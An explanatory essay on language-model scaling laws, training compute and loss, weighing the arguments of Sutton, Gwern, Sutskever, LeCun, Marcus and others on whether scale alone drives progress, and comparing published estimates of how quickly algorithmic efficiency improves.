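# Is scaling the only route to greater AI capability, and can smooth loss curves predict skills?

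## Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. By repeatedly choosing a likely piece, it can produce an answer, an essay or working computer code. As developers have trained these models with more computation, the models have improved and their average prediction error has fallen along smooth curves. Researchers describe these curves with short formulas called scaling laws, which give the expected error for a model of a given size trained on a given amount of text.

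The regularity of the curves has encouraged the beliefs that larger training runs are the only way to get more capable models and that the curves can be used to predict what larger models will be able to do. Judging either belief requires a few terms and a little arithmetic.

### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

Language models read and predict text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing about 16 billion words, which became about 23 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per word. Another tokenizer would have split the same pages into a different number of tokens (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), so token counts from different developers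 are only roughly comparable.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Parameters start with random values, so the model's first predictions are worthless. During training, the model reads real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. These small shifts, repeated over billions or trillions of tokens, produce everything the model can do at the end of training.

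Developers first run this procedure on a very large and general body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces the base model. A base model continues whatever text a user gives it, which is not the same as answering a question well. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the answers its developers want, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the work of his field as building a large computer, pretraining a model on a large unstructured dataset, and then using prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out what the model can do. He called this picture simplified and said newer methods can blur the line between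 the phases.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is a total and not a speed, although chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second. A rule of thumb gives the total from two quantities that developers often publish:

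C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads during training.

Kaplan and colleagues explained the factor of six. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, which adds four more. The rule ignores some smaller computations, but it is close to a more detailed count. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted each type of operation separately for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1% below the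 rule's estimate to 10% above it.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than eighteen years to do this. Developers finish such runs in weeks or months by dividing the work among many chips.

Run-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions. It includes only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 140 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the developer has to supply it again for every question.

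### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Suppose a text has T tokens, and let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. In words, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Only the probability of the actual token enters the sum; how the model spread the rest over the wrong candidates makes no difference. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing. A probability of one half adds 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.61. Lower is better. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity.

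The three-token sentence "Birds can fly" is short enough to work through by hand. The probabilities below are invented. The first is low because many words can open a sentence.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| can | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| fly | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The model's loss on the sentence is the average of the three numbers in the last column, which is 4.83 divided by 3, or 1.61.

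Raising e, the base of the natural logarithm, to the power of minus the loss converts a loss of 1.61 back into a probability: exp(−1.61) = 0.20. This is the typical probability the model gave to the right token, in the sense that a model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of exactly 0.20 would have had the same loss. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so 0.20 is the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Their product, 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.008, is the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, and the cube root of 0.008 is 0.20. The geometric mean is well below the ordinary average, 0.44, because a single low probability reduces it sharply.

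Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it is exp(1.61) = 5. On this sentence the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of 10.4.

Researchers prefer to measure loss on text held out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising its training text. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 23 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the loss on the training text, averaged over many steps. That is a fair substitute when the model trains on each passage only once, because its loss on a passage is then measured before it has learned from that passage.

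Losses per token can be compared only when they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. If a tokenizer cuts words into smaller pieces, each piece is easier to predict and the loss per token falls, though the model has learned nothing more. Some kinds of text are also more predictable than others. Hoffmann and colleagues reported their model's loss in bits per byte, which counts by units of stored text instead of tokens and so removes the effect of the tokenizer. The same model's loss was 0.337 on code from GitHub and 0.656, about twice as high, on philosophy papers.

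### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from the same work by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, with fitted values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The law is named after Chinchilla, the large model that the team then trained to test its conclusions.

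Each term accounts for one source of error. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. Even a perfect predictor, which assigns every continuation its true probability, could not reliably predict the name that follows "Her brother's name was", because the earlier text does not determine it. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, since a model of finite size can only approximate the perfect predictor. The third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text with a limited number of parameter updates. The second and third terms together make up the reducible loss.

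Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the case whose compute came to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP above. With these numbers in the formula, 70 billion to the power of 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by 4,870 is 0.083. Likewise 1.4 trillion to the power of 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by 2,520 is 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

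Of the total loss of 1.94, 1.69 is irreducible, so more parameters and more text can remove only about 0.25. At a loss of 1.94, the typical probability assigned to the right token is 14.4%. At 1.69, it would reach its ceiling of 18.5%.

The next table compares Chinchilla with a much smaller model and a hypothetical larger one, all with 20 training tokens per parameter. The losses are the formula's predictions, not measurements. Chinchilla and the hypothetical model are both larger than any model used to fit the formula.

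| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 18.5% |

From the second row to the third, compute increases a hundredfold and the loss falls by 0.12. The formula produces such diminishing returns because its second and third terms are power laws, so each doubling shrinks a term by the same fraction. Doubling the parameters always leaves 79% of the second term, and doubling the tokens always leaves 82% of the third, so the absolute gain is smaller each time. More parameters can make up for limited data only up to a point, and vice versa. If the training text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even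 an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 1.85.

E is the level at which the fitted loss curve flattens out, and it applies only to a particular collection of text and tokenizer. Nobody has observed it directly. In a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduced in 2026, Pachocki wrote that the floor for OpenAI's own loss measurements is unknown, though the company does not expect it to be zero.

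The remaining constants depend on how the models were trained as much as on language itself. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to models of a single design, the transformer, which nearly all language models share, and trained every model by much the same procedure. They compared their exponents with one half, the value that mathematical theory suggests for simpler cases. Both exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are lower, and the team urged future researchers to look for models and training methods that would raise them. With a larger exponent, the same increase in parameters or text would remove more of the reducible loss. The formula therefore predicts how much more scale will lower the loss if the method stays the same, but not how much a better method would lower it at the same scale.

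Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of text and in compute. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as text and compute were not in short supply. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

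Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice. They estimated that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla supported this estimate by outperforming Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, with the same training compute.

Both results are now dated. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and found somewhat different constants, and developers have since deliberately moved away from the ratio of twenty tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects to answer many questions may do better with a small model trained for much longer. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Meta's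 Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Developers still use the general shape of the law from 2020 and 2022, and they still forecast a model's loss before paying for the training run.

The scaling law predicts the average loss over all the test text from the number of parameters and training tokens. It has no terms for post-training, run-time compute or particular skills. Two claims about the record of scaling start from these gaps. The first is that better algorithms, better data and new training methods can substitute for larger training runs. The second is that a smoothly falling loss doesn't guarantee that the loss will keep falling or that a model will gain any particular skill.

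## What it means to say that only scaling works

People who say that only scaling works may mean any of four things:

- Scale is sufficient: present methods, made larger, will reach any skill of interest.
- Scale is necessary: no large gain in capability comes without a larger training run.
- Scale has contributed more than methods to the progress so far.
- Methods pay off only at scale: a better algorithm does little for a small training run and a lot for a large one.

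A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Suppose that over several years developers raised training compute a thousandfold, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given loss to a tenth. Together, the two changes have the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in compute, with compute supplying three of the four factors of ten. Scale therefore contributed more than methods. Yet it was not necessary for every large gain, because a developer who kept compute fixed would still have gained as much from better methods as from a tenfold larger run. We also can't tell from these figures whether another thousandfold increase would teach a model any particular job, so scale may or may not be sufficient.

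Other combinations are just as coherent. An engineer might think scale is necessary but not sufficient, because robots need a new kind of model that only a company with an enormous data centre could train. Her colleague might think scale is sufficient but not necessary, expecting larger versions of today's models to master everything eventually, and a cleverer algorithm to get there with a thousandth of the computing power.

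### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for scale is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, began with the price of computation, which had fallen exponentially for decades. A typical research project is too short for this to matter much, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed and try to improve their programs by building in what human experts know. Sutton observed that this always helps at first and pleases the researchers, but that progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that uses far more computation, through search (trying out many possibilities) or learning (adjusting the program to data or experience).

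Sutton gave examples from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, and programs there also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton picked these cases because they were prominent. He did not count the general methods that used a lot of compute and failed, so we can't use his examples to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed.

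An obvious objection is that search and learning are themselves algorithms. A faster computer would not have helped the chess team without a search procedure to run on it. In Sutton's own account of speech recognition, computation won once "a means was found to put it to good use". Even the vision networks contain some human knowledge, since their core operation, convolution, is based on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

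The objection is correct, but most of the lesson still holds, because Sutton was ranking methods by how much they gain from extra compute. Suppose a hand-crafted program scores 50 points and gains 2 for every tenfold increase in compute, while a general learning method scores 20 and gains 10. The hand-crafted program leads by 30 points on the original computer. The learning method catches up when compute has grown about 5,600-fold, and pulls further ahead as compute keeps growing.

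A defender of scale can add that cheap compute allows people to find good algorithms. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that researchers in the 1990s had some good ideas, but their computers allowed only small demonstrations that convinced nobody.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

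Sutton wrote about AI in general. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in 2020, made the case for language models in particular, just after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Loss keeps falling with scale. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and its loss still followed the curve for smaller models.
2. What people write depends on logic, on cause and effect and on facts about the world. A model that predicts their writing perfectly must capture all of these.
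3. Models learn the easy regularities first. Gwern counted the error in bits per character. A random guesser needs 8, a model that knows letter frequencies about 5, and one that knows how to spell 3 or 4. At about 2, sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7, and most of what then separates the model from a person is difficult, such as remembering that a character has died.
4. Memorising cannot close the gap. A model can store a few thousand sums more cheaply than it can learn to add, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. With enough text, the simplest way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic.
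5. A large enough model with enough text will therefore pick up more and more sophisticated skills without anyone building them in.

Gwern called the conclusion the strong scaling hypothesis. It is close to the claim that scale is sufficient, except that somebody must first find an architecture that scales. Gwern contrasted it with a weak scaling hypothesis, which the essay attributes to DeepMind. In the weak version, researchers have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece then improves with scale. Gwern did not think every gain required scale, since GPT-3 used an old design with known flaws and a better design could do more.

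Steps 2 to 4 describe what a nearly perfect predictor would have to know, but not how much scale it takes to get one. Gwern listed several ways scaling could fail. The model might need more text than exists, or an impossible number of parameters, or it might keep absorbing surface facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 was good evidence against these worries up to its own size. In a May 2022 follow-up, Gwern wrote that the curves had still not bent. But in the original essay, Gwern's answer to what future, larger models would learn was "I don't know", and Gwern knew of nobody who did.

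Some sceptics made more specific predictions, which have held up poorly. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post from the GPT-3 period, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. By September 2026, according to Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was describing reasoning models that conduct research, operate computers, and find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. This is a company's account of its own field, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction. It is weaker evidence that scale is sufficient, because developers had also added new kinds of training and long reasoning at run time.

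### Old algorithms on new computers, and the reverse

One hypothetical laboratory has all of today's algorithms but only the computers that a leading research group used in 2012. Another has a present-day data centre but only the algorithms of 2012. That year, Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Sutskever told Patel ran on two graphics chips.

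If the laboratory with old computers runs two chips for a month, each performing two trillion operations per second, it gets about 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a language model with 290 million parameters, about a fifth the size of GPT-2, on 5.8 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.99 for this model, which means it would typically give the right token a probability of 5%, compared with 14.4% for Chinchilla itself.

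This is too harsh, because methods have improved since Chinchilla. According to the Russian news report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimated that training algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year over the past decade. At the upper rate, four years of progress would make training about 1,300 times more efficient. But Chinchilla, a 2022 model, used 59,000 times as much compute as this laboratory has, so the laboratory would still have about 45 times too little compute to match it. It could do better by training on text written by today's large models, but it would then depend on the compute that went into those models.

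The laboratory with the new data centre would instead run short of labelled data, because AlexNet learned from pictures that people had labelled, and more chips do not produce more labels. For text, the laboratory could use a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one after another. Gwern guessed that large recurrent networks "probably would've worked", since the transformer seemed mainly to be more efficient, but noted that recurrent networks cost much more to train and are harder to spread over many machines. The laboratory would also have to think of spending a fortune on next-token prediction, an idea few people took seriously in 2012. Without later post-training methods, it might end up with a fluent text generator that made a poor assistant.

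Both laboratories do badly, which suggests that compute and algorithms do much of their work in combination. If so, it becomes hard to say which contributed more. Take some invented capability scores:

| | 2012 compute | Today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 1 | 10 |
| Today's algorithms | 5 | 100 |

The shares credited to compute and algorithms depend on which upgrade is counted first, even when the history is the same. If the computer upgrade is counted first, compute adds 9 points and algorithms add 90. If the algorithm upgrade comes first, algorithms add 4 points and compute adds 95. Annual rates such as Genewein's avoid this problem only if a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same fraction in small and large runs.

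### Where six prominent people stand

Sutskever denies that scale is sufficient. In the November 2025 interview he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over, and within days he corrected them. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported that he expected scaling to keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

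Sutskever agreed that much more compute helps in building the best system, though he pointed out that the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64 chips, so a laboratory can test a new idea with little compute. In July 2026 his company made a deal with Nvidia for about ten times more compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This fits the view that methods show their value at scale, though the company had not yet released a notable model that would let outsiders judge.

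Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, also denies that scale is sufficient, at least for language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He told an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that such models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

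Some of LeCun's reasons have held up better than others. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he describes a language model as a system with gigantic memory and retrieval that does not invent new solutions. The second claim is difficult to maintain if models now do research and break into computer systems. He made a narrower argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. No AI system learns to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does. Success at coding does not answer this argument. Sutskever offered Patel a partial reply, that evolution may have given people a long head start in vision and movement.

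Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had written by March 2026 that he had always held that "scaling would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Six months later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and declared that the "AGI era" had arrived. Whether it had depends on the definition, but Marcus can no longer assume that others agree scaling hasn't led to AGI. Even in March, the absence of AGI was only weak evidence that scaling would never produce it.

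The same post, Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive. Altman bet that there is "another new architecture to find", one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Marcus read this as a concession that scale is not sufficient, which is more than the quoted words support. Altman could expect a large gain from a new architecture and still believe that the present one would reach the same capabilities more slowly.

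The view of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is less clear. Marcus listed him among those "no longer on board" with pure scaling but did not quote him, and Gwern's remark about the weak scaling hypothesis was about his laboratory in 2020. Both suggest that he thinks scale is not sufficient, but neither is his own statement.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argued by May 2026 that the question matters less than sceptics suppose. He allowed that language models might never reach AGI and asked how long a replacement would take. To estimate this, he used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If t years have passed since the last discovery of a given importance, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next is t/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old,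 so the chance of waiting more than three years for an equally important discovery is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of one within three years. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The rule is crude, since it uses nothing about AI except a date. Alexander's more interesting argument is that new methods have allowed scaling to continue after old ones stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If language models stall, he argued, laboratories will try alternatives they already have, and progress will resume from where it stopped after a few months of confusion. On this view, the trend can continue even if scale alone is not enough. Alexander attributed most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to building up compute, which laboratories now have. But a method that learned mainly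 from the physical world, as LeCun wants, might need data that nobody has yet collected, and then a large data centre would not be enough to make up the lost time.

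## Measuring algorithmic progress as compute saved

Yearly rates such as Genewein's measure progress in algorithms by training compute saved, the standard unit. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C and a new method reaches the same level with C/f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. A method that needs half the compute has a gain of 2. This puts improvements as different as a new architecture and a cleaner dataset on one scale. Cheaper chips don't affect the gain, because compute is measured in operations rather than dollars.

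A developer who adopts the new method but still spends C should do as well as the old method would have done with f × C. Researchers call f × C the effective compute. This assumes the gain is the same for runs of both sizes.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Gopher and Chinchilla make a good first case because they used similar amounts of compute and differed mainly in how DeepMind divided it. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its run took 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla's took 5.9 × 10²³. In the Chinchilla formula, 280 billion to the power of 0.34 is about 7,800 and 300 billion to the power of 0.28 is about 1,635, which gives Gopher a predicted loss of

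L = 1.69 + 406.4/7,800 + 410.7/1,635 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.94. More than four-fifths of Gopher's reducible loss came from its shortage of text.

To convert the two losses into compute saved, we need to find the run that would reach a loss of 1.99 with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Trying a few sizes in the formula gives a model half as large as Chinchilla, trained on half as much text.

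| | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Half-size Chinchilla | 35 billion | 700 billion | 1.47 × 10²³ | 0.106 | 0.198 | 1.99 |

The half-size model matches Gopher with 1.47 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.04 × 10²³, so the gain is 5.04/1.47, or about 3.4.

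The compute Gopher's method would need to match Chinchilla depends on how we define that method. If it means training on about one token per parameter, the formula gives a model with 570 billion parameters and about 3.5 times Chinchilla's compute. If it means following Kaplan and colleagues, who advised putting most of any extra compute into parameters, the figure is about seven times. Nobody trained either of these larger models, so both figures come only from the formula. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison between Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's. They estimated a compute gain of 1.75 times for models of GPT-2's size and 4 times for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

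### A yearly rate from published losses

The most direct way to measure a decade of progress is to retrain old and new designs and count the operations. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that newer networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. For language models, Ho and colleagues used other researchers' published results and tested 25 models themselves. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known parameter counts, amounts of training text, and loss on either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older test collection.

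They then modified the Chinchilla formula so that parameters and text count for more in later years:

L = A/(N × exp(g₁t))^α + B/(D × exp(g₂t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g₁ and g₂ are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. The preferred version leaves out the irreducible loss, which could not be estimated reliably from these data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g₁ + g₂. The fit did not establish whether the savings were mostly in parameters or in text, but the estimate of the sum was more stable. It implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three, with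 an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

The paper's best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation that compounds this rate from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no gain even half that large in their data, and that some recent methods might do little for small models. In very small experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured a combined gain of only about 7.9-fold over an early recurrent network.

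Over the same nine years, physical training compute grew about a million-fold. To divide the credit between compute and algorithms, the 2024 paper used Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each upgrade's contribution over all the orders in which the upgrades could have come. In the earlier example with invented capability scores, this method would credit compute with 52 points and algorithms with 47. For real language models, compute got 60 to 95% of the credit and algorithms 5 to 40%. The transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46.

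The fitted formula treats everyone who publishes at the same time as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explained how this can bias the estimates. Suppose two laboratories report the same loss in the same month, but one used ten times as much compute because its methods were worse. The formula would show no benefit from the extra compute. When both laboratories reach a lower loss the next year, it would attribute the improvement to better algorithms, even if they simply used more chips. If the laboratories with better methods also tend to use more compute, the formula instead underestimates algorithmic progress.

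In Whitfill's simulation, the bias reached a factor of four in either direction, according to the summary *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Whitfill also applied some experimental results to the 2024 estimate and found that it overstated the growth rate ninefold, but called the exercise speculative and the evidence weak. If growth were nine times slower, the compute needed would fall by only about a tenth each year, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, a survey by one of the 2024 paper's authors, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The argument is a reason to be much less confident in the figure of three, but it does not establish a lower one.

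### Yearly rates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia covers only part of what people want from a model. The obvious alternative is benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but a benchmark stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

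score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty)).

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the parameter a sets how steeply the score changes around that point. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough other models' scores link their benchmarks.

To separate compute from methods, the team used a second equation:

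capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Estimating k requires models of different sizes built in the same way, and the main analysis used only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

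This figure depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of four times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about twenty. A smaller k produces a higher rate because it attributes less of the improvement to extra compute and more to methods. Across the three generations, the plausible range is 1 to 50 times a year. The team also estimated k from all the models with known compute and got a rate of only 2.7 times a year, but that approach probably understates the contribution of methods, because models with more compute are often also newer and better designed.

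The largest widely cited estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of a series of scores, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

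The rates ranged from a factor of 2 per year to about 30,000, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was 57, which the title rounds to 60. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

Part of this spread has little to do with algorithms. As Scher pointed out, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used far more compute than the score required, not because training became ten times more efficient in a week. Critics suspected that Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, were responsible for the whole result, so Scher removed both. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

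Even a fairly smooth record would not give a single rate of progress. Ho (2024) explained in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that researchers who draw such lines must choose a level of performance, and that the rate depends on which level they choose. Fitting one formula to all the data avoids this choice but requires assuming a particular scaling law. In the 2024 paper, which also used such lines, the time for compute to halve was 6 months at GPT-2's level of loss and 15 months at that of Megatron-LM, another model from 2019.

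### Why the estimates differ

These rates compound quickly. For a model trained today, the next table gives the share of its training compute that an equally good model would need in two years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | Share needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, with Whitfill's speculative correction | 1.1 times | 6 years | 80% |
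| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 14% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 months | 3% |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 months | 0.4% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months | 0.03% |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. This determines how soon a less wealthy company can build something as good as last year's best model. A developer at the frontier wants to know how much better the next record-setting model would be with improved methods and the same compute. That is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a large training run using the old method, which usually nobody has done.

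Catch-up can be much faster. The first developer to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary, and its success shows others that the goal is achievable. Followers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but only because the calculation excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't show how to go beyond it.

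MIRI's estimate deliberately includes distilled models, since a company trying to catch up will use whatever help it can get. The Rosetta Stone paper's main estimate excludes them, but when Ho and colleagues included them, their rate fell only from six to about five. Distillation therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two studies unless many of the models they treated as independent were also distilled. That is possible, because developers seldom disclose how they trained a model.

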